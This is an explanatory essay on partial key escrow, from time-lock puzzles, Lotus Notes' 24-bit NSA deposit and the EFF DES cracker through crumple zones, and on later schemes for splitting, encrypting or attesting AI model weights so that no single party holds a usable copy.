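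The maker can't spend a day on every puzzle, but she knows the two primes, which give her a shortcut. Suppose n is 77, the starting number is 2 and the solver must square six times. He gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. (With numbers this small, the results soon repeat.) Six squarings turn 2 into 2^64. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can compute (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 and reduce the exponent modulo 60, which leaves 2^4, or 16. To use this shortcut, the solver would have to factor n, which takes far longer than the squaring when the primes are large.

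Rivest and colleagues list the limits of their method. A faster computer still finishes sooner, though they expected an intelligence agency's best machine to be only a small constant factor faster than one a consumer could buy. The puzzle also gets closer to being solved only while somebody is computing, so a ten-year puzzle left untouched for its first five years will be solved about fifteen years after it was made. They thought the method best suited to delays of under a month.

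The squaring puzzle sets a minimum wait for each key, however many computers the searcher has, but it does not increase the total computation needed to recover many keys. A government with 10,000 computers and 10,000 one-day puzzles could give each machine its own puzzle and have all the keys by the next day, the same rate as with a key search that takes one machine a day. Bellare and Goldwasser cared mainly about the total, and in their patent they treat extra processors as one more resource to allow for when setting the amount of work. But a user who wanted time to hear about a seizure, or to challenge it in court, would prefer the puzzle.

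Rivest and colleagues had no way to prove to an observer that a time-lock puzzle contained anything worthwhile. The cut-and-choose check can do this because it works with any capsule, including these puzzles.

### Encrypting by another route

Every check so far applies only to the deposit, so a user could deposit the right key in a valid capsule and then encrypt with a different key.

Bellare and Goldwasser credit Kilian and Leighton with pointing out that a user who chooses her own keys may be able to evade escrow by hiding a second key inside the first. For instance, she might choose her listed public key so that it also encodes another public key, whose private half nobody has deposited. Friends who know how to extract the second key could use it to encrypt messages to her. The remedy is for the user and the trustees to generate the key together, so that she cannot control the result.

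That does not stop her from encrypting a message with unescrowed software before she encrypts it with the escrowed key. The patent proposes that senders attach a proof to each encrypted message, showing that they used the prescribed method to produce it from text they know. Alternatively, a tamper-resistant chip could encrypt the message and certify the result. Either would catch a sender who skipped the escrowed system, but the proof would succeed even if the text underneath were already encrypted. The police would discover this only after obtaining a court order, assembling the trustees and doing the search.

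The patent also covers keys that last for a single conversation and require no registration by the user. The sender takes the first eight bits of a 56-bit key, splits them into pieces, encrypts each piece for one trustee and sends the pieces along with the message. With the help of all the trustees, investigators can recover the eight bits, but they must search for the other 48. A dishonest sender could transmit junk instead of the real pieces. Bellare and Goldwasser suggest detecting this by adding a proof to the pieces and letting an outside party, separate from the police, tap lines only to check these proofs. The checker would learn nothing about the keys, but the public might still be uneasy about a second set of wiretaps.

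### One division instead of 250 rounds

Ten years later, Azimian and colleagues proposed a much simpler check for partial key escrow. They used an encryption system by Kevin McCurley in which each user has two secrets. One is the pair of primes whose product is her public number N. The other is an exponent S, from which she computes the second part of her public key, y = 16^S modulo N. She needs only S to read her messages.

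She deposits the primes and withholds S. The trustee checks that the primes are genuine by dividing N by them, and from their length he knows roughly how much work he may face. To find S, he can work with each prime separately and combine the answers, whereas an outsider without the primes has to work modulo the whole of N.

With primes of 11 and 23, for example, N is 253, and if S is 3 then y is 48. Modulo 11, the successive powers of 16 are 5, 3, 4, 9 and 1, and 48 leaves a remainder of 4, the third entry. Modulo 23, the list has eleven entries, and 48 leaves a remainder of 2, again the third. The trustee needs to search only these two short lists, while an outsider has to search a single list of 55 entries. Azimian and colleagues recommended primes of 400 to 500 bits, which they expected to make recovery possible occasionally but not routinely.

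They claimed two advantages. One, which they called independence, is that a user can change S without telling the trustee, because the primes remain valid. They wrote that earlier systems did not allow this, although the 1996 patent already claimed a way to change the withheld part of a key without a new deposit or a new check. But if a trustee recovers S and reveals it, the user should choose new primes as well as a new S, since knowing the old S may help others factor N.

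The other advantage is "provable partiality", which means that any fast method of recovering the secret from the deposit would also solve a famous problem that mathematicians have long failed to solve quickly. The aim was to rule out surprises like the 1996 attack on Micali's scheme.

The proof provides less reassurance than the name suggests. In a 2005 version, Azimian and colleagues argued that a fast way to break the system with the primes in hand would also solve the discrete logarithm problem (finding an exponent such as S) modulo a prime of a certain type. That argument applies to the trustee. The final version warns that the problem must not be an easy case, but its attacker has only the public values and the encrypted message, as an outsider would, so it doesn't address the trustee's remaining work. Both versions also define "fast" by how the effort grows as numbers get longer, so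 neither shows how many steps an attack would take with a user's particular 450-bit primes.

The scheme does not prevent early recovery either. Its single trustee has the primes from the first day and y is public, so he can begin looking for S at once. Azimian and colleagues suggest that users change S often to make this harder. But with the number field sieve, the fast method they mention, most of the computing depends only on the prime. A trustee who had done that part once could probably find each new S for the same primes with a small fraction of the original computing.

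## 1996 to 2026: partial escrow in use, faster computers and the case against escrow

The best-known product to use partial key escrow was Lotus Notes, an office program for email and shared documents. Its export edition had used 40-bit keys. On 17 January 1996, less than five months after Shamir first described partial key escrow, Lotus announced a new export edition that used 64-bit keys but gave 24 of the bits to the American government.

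### Twenty-four bits for the government

Lotus called the method "Differential Workfactor Cryptography". According to its description, which a member of the cypherpunks list reposted in *Re: Lotus Notes* (1996), the program picked a random 64-bit key whenever it had data to encrypt. The export edition then encrypted 24 bits of that key with an RSA public key supplied by the government and attached the result to the data. The recipient got the whole key in the usual way, encrypted under the recipient's own public key. Data used only by the North American edition carried no such attachment.

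According to a text quoted by Cordian (1998), the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence agency, held the matching private key. The NSA could read the 24 bits and only had to search for the other 40. Anyone else had to search all 64, which have 2^24 (about 17 million) times as many possible values. At the prices Blaze and colleagues estimated for custom chips in 1996, a search would have cost the NSA about a tenth of a cent and an outsider about $10,000.

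Customers abroad therefore gained real protection against business rivals and thieves, but none against the NSA, which still had 40 bits to search. That search took so little computing that it did little to prevent bulk reading. The NSA, rather than a separate trustee, held the private key from the first day, so it could technically use the key without a court order or anyone's cooperation.

Every exported copy contained the same public key. In *Lotus key breaking?*, Edwards (1996) passed on a newsletter's complaint that this was a single point of failure, and wondered whether volunteers should try to crack the key. If anyone had stolen or worked out the private key, every customer abroad would have had only 40 bits of protection. Under full escrow, the same breach would have left them with none, so depositing only part of the key had some value.

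Lotus said it was giving customers the best security possible and still opposed the regulations that made such complexity necessary. Some people doubted that customers abroad knew about the arrangement. In January 1998, *Silly Shrinkwrapped Encryption* (1998) asked whether Lotus had told them how the editions differed, and expressed the hope that somebody would use a debugger to find out how the program handed over the bits. Cordian wanted someone to extract the NSA's public key and publish it. As late as March 2004, Prekrolyjip (2004) posted an account of the feature on a Notes support forum and asked, "Can this be true??"

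Micali had worried that trustees could not tell what users had deposited, but in Notes it was the users who could not easily tell what the program was depositing for them.

### The same work on faster machines

American officials said in the 1990s that decrypting a single DES message would take a multimillion-dollar network of computers several months. To refute them, EFF built a machine for less than $250,000 and entered it in a public contest in July 1998. It tried more than 88 billion keys a second and found the 56-bit key in 56 hours, after searching about a quarter of the possible keys. The chip company Rambus puts the speed at 92 billion keys a second, from over 37,000 search units working at once.

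At 88 billion keys a second, one machine would take about 53 minutes to try all 2^48 values of the part of the key that Shamir wanted to withhold. Matching Denning's estimate of one minute per search would have required just over 50 of these machines, assuming that a trial in Shamir's scheme takes as long as a DES trial. Running continuously for three years, one machine could complete about 30,000 searches, or roughly $8 of hardware per search. A second machine would have cost less, because most of the budget went on research and design.

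Searching the 40 bits that Lotus left to the NSA would have taken the machine 12.5 seconds at most and about six on average. On the same assumption about trial speed, it could have recovered about five million Notes keys in a year. In January 1999, according to EFF's *Cracking DES*, the machine joined nearly 100,000 ordinary computers on the internet and found another DES key in 22 hours and 15 minutes. Together they reached 245 billion keys a second, fast enough to try every 48-bit key in 19 minutes.

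Faster computers shorten the NSA's search and an outsider's by the same factor. A message sent in 1996 keeps its 1996 key, so somebody who recorded it can wait until computers are fast enough to find that key.

The squaring puzzles of Rivest and colleagues were supposed to give a more predictable delay, because a solver cannot divide the work among many machines. In April 1999 Rivest set one for the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, and he intended it to take another 35 years to solve. The laboratory promised to open a time capsule when somebody solved it.

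Rivest had to guess how fast future computers would be. *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions* gives his estimate that a computer could do 3,000 squarings a second in 1999. He assumed that this speed would grow by 22% a year until 2012, a thirteenfold increase, and then by 7.5% a year until 2034, a further fivefold increase. Someone who always used the latest machine would do 94.6 billion squarings in the first year and about 80 trillion in total by 2034, so he set the puzzle at 80 trillion. On these assumptions, more than nine-tenths of the work would be done after 2012.

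Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, solved the LCS35 puzzle on 15 April 2019. MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* reports that he used a processor found in ordinary desktop computers. The computation took three years and three months, according to Rivest's *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (2019). That works out to about 780,000 squarings a second, some fourteen times the speed Rivest's forecast implied for a 2017 computer.

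A second team, Cryptophage, finished on 10 May after two months. It ran a new squaring method by Erdinç Öztürk on a reprogrammable chip and did roughly 15 million squarings a second, 5,000 times the 1999 speed.

Neither had found a way to avoid the squarings. Rivest told MIT CSAIL that this part of the puzzle "remains unbroken", but that the resources needed for each squaring had fallen much further than he predicted. He described his forecast as within a factor of two, since the puzzle lasted 20 years instead of 35. That seems generous, because Fabrot did not start until about 2016, and by 2019 the whole puzzle could be solved in two months. Rivest's replacement puzzle should take at least 15 years, according to MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations*.

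### The case against escrow

In May 1997, eleven cryptographers and security specialists, including Blaze, Diffie and Rivest, published *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997), which set out the general case against giving governments access to encryption keys. It begins with the police's demands for keys within two hours, at any time of day, without the user's knowledge, and for live communications as well as stored files. The report argues that these demands cause most of the trouble, whatever cryptography a designer uses to meet them.

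Users have little need for key escrow. A company may want to recover an absent employee's files, but if two people lose the key to a telephone call, they can call again with a new one. Yet all users would bear the risks. An escrow agent's employees could sell keys or give in to blackmail, and its database would attract thieves because the keys in it could open so many people's messages. A thief might also use one stolen key to get others, for example by using a police officer's signing key to forge requests to the escrow agent.

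Abelson and colleagues also objected that escrow destroys forward secrecy. With forward secrecy, the computers at each end of a call create a fresh key and delete it afterwards, so nobody can decrypt a recording of the call later, even by breaking into the computers. Escrow requires somebody to keep the means of recovering that key for as long as the police might ask for it.

The system would also have to work on a very large scale. The United States alone had more than 17,000 police agencies, and the report projected about 100 million internet users worldwide by 2000. For each request, an agent would have to identify the officer, authenticate the court order, check that it covered the right person and dates, recover the key and deliver it securely, all within two hours. Abelson and colleagues thought nobody knew how to build a secure system on this scale. Even the NSA's experts had made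 mistakes with Clipper, and researchers found several flaws in it after it was introduced.

After the director of the FBI and the British prime minister had called for access again, all eleven wrote *Keys under doormats* with four new colleagues (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). The paper found that the damage from such access would be even greater than in the 1990s. Companies were rapidly adopting forward secrecy. Many also used a single temporary key both to encrypt messages and to prove that nobody had altered them, so an outsider who obtained the key could forge messages as well as read them.

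By then there was also evidence that building access into a network can make it less secure. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown people tapped the telephones of 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister, through Vodafone's equipment for lawful wiretaps. When the NSA tested telephone switches designed to meet official wiretapping requirements, it found security problems in every one.

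"Keys Under Doormats" (2015) suggested that jurisdiction might be the greatest obstacle. If a British company's messaging app has users in China, must the company give the Chinese police access? Would French companies use a system whose keys Americans held?

Partial key escrow is most useful against dishonest insiders and thieves, who would still have to search for the rest of each key. The 1997 report's warning about a fast new route to people's messages is worded for systems that supply "a whole key" or the decrypted text, and a partial deposit supplies neither. But the protection depends on how much work the search takes. With EFF's machine, a thief who had the NSA's private key for Notes could have opened a message every few seconds.

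Partial escrow does less for forward secrecy. The agent must still keep the deposited bits, so old conversations stay recoverable, and searching for the missing bits gets faster every year. A long search might at least prevent forgery, because both parties to a call would have stopped using the key before anyone found it.

Partial escrow does not address the arguments about scale and jurisdiction. Someone must still decide which governments qualify and must check every request, and the search uses up part of the two-hour deadline. A 53-minute search would fit, but a government that bought many machines to meet the deadline could also run many searches, which partial escrow was meant to prevent.

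### Crumple zones

Two American computer scientists, Charles Wright and Mayank Varia, revived the idea of deliberate expense in 2018. In his talk *Crypto Crumple Zones* that January, Wright (2018) complained, much as Micali had 25 years earlier, that the debate offered only two absolutist positions.

Their scheme has no escrow agent and no deposit. The two explained in The CyberWire's podcast *Crypto crumple zones* (2018) that neither users nor software developers ever need to send the government anything. A messaging app generates a random key of 128 or 256 bits, as it does now. It then uses that key to pick a second key from a much smaller set, such as 2^60 possibilities, and encrypts the message with the second key. To find the second key, the police must try the possibilities with a calculation closely modelled on Bitcoin mining, for which very efficient hardware already exists.

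Wright estimated that trying 2^60 possibilities would cost about $1,000 at the cheapest American electricity prices. Ten more bits would raise the cost to about $1 million. These figures may be too high. They imply a cost of about $60 for 2^56 trials, more than the $38 that Blaze and colleagues had estimated for a DES search 22 years earlier. Each Bitcoin-style trial takes more computation than a DES trial, but chips had improved enormously in the meantime.

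A price of $1,000 would not deter a criminal who expected to make $10,000 from a message. Wright and Varia therefore added an entry puzzle, which a searcher must solve before starting on any message. Solving it requires a calculation, based on a recent attack on public-key cryptography, that they priced at between $150 million and $2 billion. Varia recommended changing the puzzle every year or two, according to Route Fifty's *Crypto crumpling could solve the encryption conundrum* (2018).

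The total cost of n messages is C = I + M × n, where I is the price of entry and M is the price per message. If entry costs $2 billion and each message $1,000, a government pays $2,000,001,000 for its first message. A million messages cost $3 billion, or $3,000 each, and a billion cost about $1 trillion.

Wright and Varia's puzzles are as hard for the police as for anyone else, and only willingness to pay for solving them separates the police from criminals. Their scheme differs from partial key escrow in this respect, although *Seldom*, the anonymity-network paper, presents it as a continuation. *Judge, Jury & Encryptioner* misleadingly describes the scheme as using time-lock puzzles, even though an agency can spread the search for a message key over as many machines as it can afford.

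Later in 2018, *A Cryptographic Airbag for Metadata* (Wright and Varia, 2018) applied the same method to records of who called whom, which American telephone companies hold and the government may demand. It proposes that the company encrypt each record with a separate 53-bit key, which would cost about $8 to find. Watching one suspect who makes 100 calls a month would then cost about $10,000 a year, and watching all 300 million Americans would cost $2.88 trillion a year. An encrypted index would let investigators pay to find one person's records without opening everybody's.

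Crumple zones avoid several of the problems that Abelson and colleagues identified, because they have no agents to bribe, no database of deposited keys and no requests to authenticate. But anyone who stole the answer to the entry puzzle from a government that had solved it would presumably save up to $2 billion and pay only the price per message until the next puzzle came into use.

Wright acknowledged two other limits. He said the scheme suits representative democracies, because in a country like North Korea the ruler could spend whatever he liked on tracking down critics. It also gives no guarantee to anyone whose messages are worth more than the cost of recovery, such as a candidate for high office or the head of a large technology company.

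The podcast's host asked about investigators who have a whole phone but don't know which message matters. Varia answered that designers could set a high price for each phone and a low one for each message on it. They could also charge separately for each region, app or pair of users.

Wright gave three replies to the objection that computers get faster. Designers can keep making the puzzles harder, set the initial difficulty with the next ten years in mind, and combine the scheme with other safeguards, including key escrow. He also saw a benefit for the police. If the price of computing halves every eighteen months, a search costs a quarter as much after three years, which might make it affordable in an old murder case.

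The first reply protects only future messages, because nobody can strengthen a message that an eavesdropper has already recorded. The second is expensive for the police. On Wright's assumption, a search that costs $1,000 today will cost about $10 in ten years, so a search meant to cost $1,000 then must cost about $100,000 now. Combining the scheme with escrow would distinguish the police from outsiders again, but it would also bring back the agents and their databases.

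In December 2018, Varia wrote in *A Roadmap for Exceptional Access Research* that no existing proposal for exceptional access was strong enough to use in practice, and that deploying any of them would put the wider digital system at risk. He hoped that several weak safeguards might work together, but he saw no remedy for the international consequences, because other governments, some with less regard for their citizens' rights, could quickly copy whatever access the United States required.

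### The dispute in 2026

Varia wrote in 2018 that more than half the world's population already lived under laws requiring that encrypted content be recoverable. The argument over such requirements was still going on in June 2026, when the Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel gave a lecture on it. *The Ongoing Crypto Wars* (Preneel, 2026) discusses a 2022 European Commission proposal against child sexual abuse material and a method for finding such material without recovering a key.

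The method, client-side scanning, uses software on the user's device to compute a hash of each picture before encrypting it and compare the result with the hashes of known abuse images. Unlike the hashes used for commitments, these are the same or similar for pictures that look alike, even after compression or rotation. Critics cited in *Seldom* doubt that governments would limit scanning to abuse material. Researchers have also made pictures that look like abuse images to a person but have the hashes of unrelated content, so someone could use the list of known images to track that content secretly.

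Cryptographers also continue to design new forms of access. Seldom is a network that hides its users' identities but lets a group of independent bodies reveal a user's identity to the police. The network stores an encrypted identity for every outgoing connection. The group votes on each request and later publishes all requests and decisions so that the public can spot abuse. The police learn who made a connection but cannot read what it carried. Once the group agrees, the police get the identity without a long search, so users' protection depends on the members' independence, as it did with Micali's five judges.

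Monteiro (2026), in *Security Is Not Enough*, calls this kind of research "lawful-surveillance protocols" and argues that its success would not settle the dispute. People who defend privacy only as a form of security would have little argument against a system that gave governments access without weakening anyone's security. Varia had already told the CyberWire in 2018 that a society might decide it did not want such access even if it were technically possible, and that his own paper could then go "on a shelf never to be used".

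## 2018 onward: splitting a model's parameters and measuring what the missing part costs

The closest published counterpart of partial key escrow for model weights is model splitting, which gives each of several parties a different part of a model. Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018), at the AI company DeepMind, proposed it in *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting*. They wanted to let two or more parties train a model together while preventing anyone from training or running it without everyone's consent. They do not mention key escrow, but they measured how much computing a party needs to replace the part it lacks, which Shamir and Micali also had to estimate.

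### Alice, Bob and the missing layer

A neural network arranges its weights in layers. Each layer does arithmetic on the numbers it receives and passes its results, called activations, to the next. In Martic and colleagues' example, Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds the rest. They train the model together in steps.

1. Alice puts a training example through her layer.
2. She sends the activations to Bob.
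3. Bob runs the remaining layers and compares the output with the correct answer. He then works backwards through his layers to find out how to change each weight to reduce the error.
4. He sends Alice the gradients, which are numbers that indicate how her activations should change.
5. She uses them to adjust her own layer.

Neither party has to show the other any weights. If either stops cooperating, the other has an incomplete model that does not work. The arithmetic is the same as in ordinary training, so the only real overhead is communication.

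To use the model without Alice, Bob can fill her layer with random numbers and retrain until the model performs as well as before. Martic and colleagues call this model completion. They assume Bob has all the training data and everything else except the missing weights.

Bob is like a trustee who holds 72 bits of a 128-bit key. The same measurements would apply to a custodian who received all but one layer of a model, because he too would have to retrain the missing layer. However, Bob's retrained layer differs from the original, though it works equally well, whereas a key search recovers the original key. Bob can also start retraining on the day he receives his part, so model splitting does not prevent early recovery.

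### A scale from 0 to 1

Martic and colleagues define the hardness of completion as the expected cost of retraining divided by the cost of the original training, using the fastest retraining method available:

hardness = lowest expected value of (retraining cost ÷ original training cost)

Hardness is the fewest training steps needed to restore the model, divided by the number used to train it originally. If the original training took 100,000 steps and the fastest method restores the model in 40,000, the hardness is 0.4. It cannot be more than 1, because Bob can always ignore the weights he has and train a new model from scratch. A value near 0 means that withholding the missing part gives almost no protection.

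They also measured how much training it took to regain only part of the performance. If an untrained network gets 99.9% of its answers wrong and the fully trained one gets 25% wrong, a network that has come 90% of the way gets about 32.5% wrong. The training needed to get back to that level is expressed as a fraction of the training originally needed to reach it, not of the whole training run.

### What retraining cost

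The experiments covered five models. AlexNet and ResNet50 classify photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. A3C and Rainbow learn to play Atari games by reinforcement learning, or trial and error, and IMPALA learns the same way on the three-dimensional levels of DeepMind Lab. The researchers trained each model, reset one part of it to random values and retrained it. They repeated every experiment with three to ten random starting points.

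They mainly compared two methods. One retrains the whole model, including the weights Bob already has, and the other freezes those weights and trains only the missing part. Retraining everything usually worked better. With Bob's weights frozen, neither image model regained its full performance. For A3C, they also tried a larger replacement part, which did worse, and different kinds of random numbers to fill the gap, which made no clear difference.

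Regaining full performance took about 40% of the original training in many cases, and about 35% for ResNet50, whichever part was missing. Most of the performance came back much sooner. ResNet50 regained 90% of its performance with 2% to 15% of the training originally needed to reach that level, and AlexNet regained 80% with 8% to 23%. Unlike a half-finished key search, which may yield nothing, retraining that stops early can produce a model nearly as good as the original.

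The game-playing models were generally harder to complete, and accepting a lower score saved less training. These models learn from games they play themselves, so one that loses a layer plays badly and has to rediscover useful moves before it can learn from them. Rainbow keeps a record of its last million moves. Full recovery took between 38% and 51% of the original training when the researchers kept that record, and about 70% when they erased it. The remaining work therefore depends on which training records Bob has as well as which weights he lacks.

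The number of missing parameters had almost no effect. The table gives the median cost for several parts of two models, using whichever of the two main methods was faster.

| Missing part | Share of the model's parameters | Cost of regaining full performance |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, first layer | 0.14% | 39% |
| AlexNet, largest layer | 65% | 41% |
| A3C, first layer | 0.6% | 66% |
| A3C, largest layer | 93% | 33% |
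| A3C, part that predicts the score | 0.04% | 11% |

Repairing A3C after removing 93% of its parameters took half as much training as repairing it after removing its first layer, which holds 0.6% of them. Martic and colleagues suggest that the first layer matters more because all the later ones depend on its output. They also built a large AlexNet with about 55 million parameters and a small one with about 7 million, and found no significant difference in how hard the two were to repair.

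Each extra bit of a key that the owner withholds doubles the search, but a developer who withholds twice as many parameters has no reason to expect any more protection. The location of the missing parameters can matter more than their number. Martic and colleagues removed whole layers, and they expected a model with a few parameters missing from every layer to be easy to complete. Dropout, a common training technique, switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

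### An upper limit but no lower one

The definition is based on the fastest retraining method, but nobody can try every method, so each experiment shows only that completing the model takes no more than a certain amount of retraining. Martic and colleagues call their results an upper bound and write, "It is likely that much faster retraining procedures exist."

Their training settings suggest that they were right. Training usually begins with large adjustments to the weights and later switches to smaller ones, and accuracy often jumps at the switch. AlexNet's original training first switched after 60,000 batches of pictures, and its retraining switched after 30,000. Whichever layer was missing, AlexNet needed half the original number of batches to come 90% of the way back. ResNet50's retraining switched after 20,000 batches, and 35% of its original training was at most 21,000. The results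 may therefore partly reflect when the researchers chose to switch, and an earlier switch might have reduced the training needed to complete the model.

A custodian who holds most of a model therefore can't promise the developer that completing it will take at least 40% of the original cost, or any other minimum. For a model that cost $100 million to train, 40% would be $40 million, enough to deter most thieves. A method that needed only 2% would cost $2 million, and the developer might never learn that someone had found it. Bellare and Goldwasser made the same objection to partial key escrow, but a cipher's designer can at least point to years of failed attempts to find a shortcut, whereas model completion has had far less scrutiny.

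Martic and colleagues note that an attacker might also have kept activations from earlier training or be able to insert his own training data, but they did not test either advantage. They also suggest designing networks to be hard to complete, since a computer can measure this difficulty automatically. But it can measure only against the retraining methods it has, so the developer would still have no guaranteed minimum difficulty. They conclude that splitting might be feasible where training is very expensive, and that its security needs more investigation.

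### Later results on language models

In their survey *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) note the "relatively small amount of prior work" on splitting models to share control and call for further proofs of concept. They suggest that splitting could help several investors, or state-backed institutes in different countries, train a model together.

A larger body of research splits models to keep data private. In *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models* (2026), for example, a client runs the first six layers of the language model GPT-2 on its private text, and a server runs the other six. This is the same arrangement as Alice and Bob's, but the aim is to hide the text from the server. Splitting the model doesn't reliably hide it. According to *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy*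 (2026), an attacker who saw the activations could rebuild about 14% of test documents exactly, and one who also saw the gradients could rebuild 38%. These figures measure the leakage of text rather than weights, but they show how much information the two sides exchange during training.

Language models may also be easier to complete than the models of 2018. Martic and colleagues found that ResNet50 regained partial performance with less training than AlexNet. ResNet50 has skip connections, which carry numbers past a group of layers and add them back in afterwards, and AlexNet does not. Today's language models generally have them too. *All is Not Lost* (2025) reports that language models tolerate missing layers, partly because these connections let neighbouring layers substitute for each other to some extent. When a computer fails during training, its method rebuilds the lost layers from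 the ones on either side. Although the method wasn't designed to get around a custodian, the result is another reason not to treat 40% as a minimum.

The most direct measurement on a language model comes from Pluralis Research, a company that works on training models across many people's computers. In *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026), each participant holds a few layers. A participant could collect every layer by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under new names, so the system keeps changing the weights in ways that cancel out. If one layer multiplies by 4 and the next by 6, together they multiply by 24. The system might double the first number and halve the second, giving 8 and 3. The product is still 24, but someone who combines the old 4 with the new 3 gets 12.

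Long and colleagues tested this on a version of Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters. A model assembled from mismatched layers predicted text about as badly as an untrained one. Retraining it to a fixed standard took at least 60% of the computation needed to reach that standard from scratch, even though the attacker had a copy of every layer. With a change every 30 seconds, the protection slowed the model by about 3% and increased its graphics memory use by about 10%.

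That 60% is also an upper bound, because it applies only to the retraining methods that Long and colleagues tried. They describe one situation in which an attacker's cost would fall close to zero, though they consider it impractical to bring about. They also assume most participants are honest, and they ran their tests on a single machine. They acknowledge that the design makes oversight harder, because nobody can assemble the weights to inspect them for safety or disable them.

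### A small part that stays with the owner

Another group of schemes keeps a small but essential part of the computation with the model's owner. *SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Microsoft, aims to run most of a model on customers' laptops and phones without letting anyone steal it. It splits each of selected tables of weights into two that add up to the original. The owner keeps the one with the most important patterns, and the customer's device gets the other. In tests on three language models, removing fewer than ten such patterns from a single layer could make a model's predictions useless.

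The owner and the device must cooperate every time the model runs. Suppose one weight is 7 and the layer's input is 3. The owner splits the weight into a secret 5, which he keeps, and an exposed 2, which the device holds. A device that saw enough inputs and outputs could work out the secret weights, so the owner adds a random 4 to the input and sends 3 + 4 = 7. The device returns 2 × 7 = 14. The owner has already calculated 2 × 4 = 8, which he subtracts to get 6. He then adds 5 × 3 = 15 to get 21, which equals the original weight times the original input, 7 × 3. The real protocol does this arithmetic modulo a large number, so the masked input looks completely random.

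Refael and colleagues simulated a simplified Llama 2 and estimated that the owner would do only about 1.5% of the operations. They also tried to restore the exposed part of another model, Phi-2, by retraining it on a public dataset. Several of the splits resisted this, but restoration became easier as they exposed more of the model. The retraining adjusted only a small number of added weights, so the test gives little indication of what a determined attacker would have to spend.

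Jain, Lokam and colleagues (2025) supply the formal proofs in *SLIP-SEC*. They call a split safe if an attacker who has the exposed part can copy the model no better than he could by questioning the complete model and studying its answers. They prove that the masked messages reveal nothing more if the split is safe, but not that any particular split is safe. The protection therefore still depends on how hard it is to work out the missing part from the exposed one. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) reports weaknesses in schemes that mask data with noise prepared in advance, and lists SLIP among schemes of that type.

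*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) sets out a similar goal, a model that anyone could download but that would work properly only with the owner's permission for each question. Adding a permission check does not work, because a user who has the whole program can delete the check. In slides on *OML*, Cheng (2025) describes the ideal as a very small portion of "critical compute" that the owner controls, while users run the rest. *OML* proves that no such scheme is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited permitted questions. Every answer helps the attacker imitate the model, so the owner has to limit how many they get.

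The version that Sentient, the company behind OML, has built gives the model's host all of the weights in usable form. The host agrees to report every question it receives, as Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath (2025) explain in *Training AI to be Loyal*. The owner has trained the model to give unusual answers to thousands of secret questions. Inspectors pose as customers and ask some of them, and the host loses a deposit if it gives the secret answer without having reported the question. A host that hides 10% of its traffic has about a 0.5% chance of answering 50 such questions without being caught. Cheng concedes that these checks can't detect private use.

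An owner who takes part in every computation can stop the model at any time. That protects the owner well but would defeat one of the main purposes of escrow, because if the developer went bankrupt or refused to cooperate, a custodian with only the exposed part would have to resort to retraining.

### Computing on weights that nobody can read

Two older techniques offer stricter protection. One is homomorphic encryption, which Rivest and two colleagues proposed in 1978. It allows a computer to do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A custodian could run an encrypted model, but only someone with the key could read the output, and several parties could share that key.

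Secure multiparty computation instead splits each number into random-looking shares and lets the parties compute on their shares. Suppose a weight is 7 and the arithmetic is modulo 17. One party holds 15 and the other holds 9, which add up to 24, or 7 modulo 17. To multiply the weight by 3, each party multiplies its own share by 3, and they get 11 and 10. These add up to 21, or 4 modulo 17, the same result as 7 × 3. Neither party sees the 7. Multiplying two secret numbers together is harder and requires the parties to exchange messages, which accounts for much of the overhead.

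Either technique lets the parties share control of a model without relying on the difficulty of retraining. But neither gives partial access in the sense of partial key escrow, because a custodian without the necessary key or shares has nothing useful to start from, and no work remains once the other parties agree.

Martic and colleagues proposed splitting a model's parameters because homomorphic encryption and multiparty computation were too slow for training large networks. They put the computing overhead per multiplication at more than 1,000 times for homomorphic encryption and more than 24 times for multiparty computation. Reuel and colleagues still reported a hundredfold slowdown for the best systems. *Federated Inference* (2026) measured multiparty computation on small networks at 50 to 200 times the normal running time, excluding messaging delays.

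Researchers can now run much larger models this way, but very slowly. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), multiparty computation took about five minutes per token (a word or part of a word) on a model with seven billion parameters. At that rate, a 400-token answer would take about 33 hours. The test also assumed all three parties followed the rules. Most evaluations still use models about the size of BERT, a 2018 language model with a few hundred million parameters at most.

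Homomorphic encryption is improving too. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (2026) describes Themis, a system that processes a 128-token input with an eight-billion-parameter model on one high-end graphics processor. An earlier system took almost 28 minutes, and Themis is 4.5 times faster, so it needs about six. *Cachemir* (2026) tests text generation with the same model, and *TurboFHE* (2026) spreads the work over several processors. However, the six-minute figure is for hiding a user's question from the company that runs the model. The company can still read its own weights, and also encrypting those would presumably take longer. Cheng, Contente and colleagues, whose design does encrypt the weights, put the overhead at between 1,000 and 100,000 times and consider it infeasible for full-scale language models.

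Secure enclaves have far less overhead. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites benchmarks in which they add less than 7% to the running time, though their users have to trust the hardware.

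## 2024 to 2026: encrypted weights whose key is released on conditions

A secure enclave is a hardware-protected area of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator should not be able to read. Enclaves let a developer put a model on somebody else's computers, such as a customer's, without handing over readable weights. The developer sends the weights encrypted and releases the decryption key only to an enclave whose hardware and software it has verified.

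A custodian in this arrangement has the encrypted file from the start and waits for the key, whereas the escrow agents of the 1990s held keys to messages they did not have.

### How a machine proves what it is running

Engineers call this proof attestation. As the machine starts, it computes a hash, called a measurement, of the software it loads. Changing one character of the software produces a completely different measurement. The processor signs the measurement with a private key built into the chip. Only that key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. A certificate from the manufacturer confirms that the public key belongs to a genuine chip.

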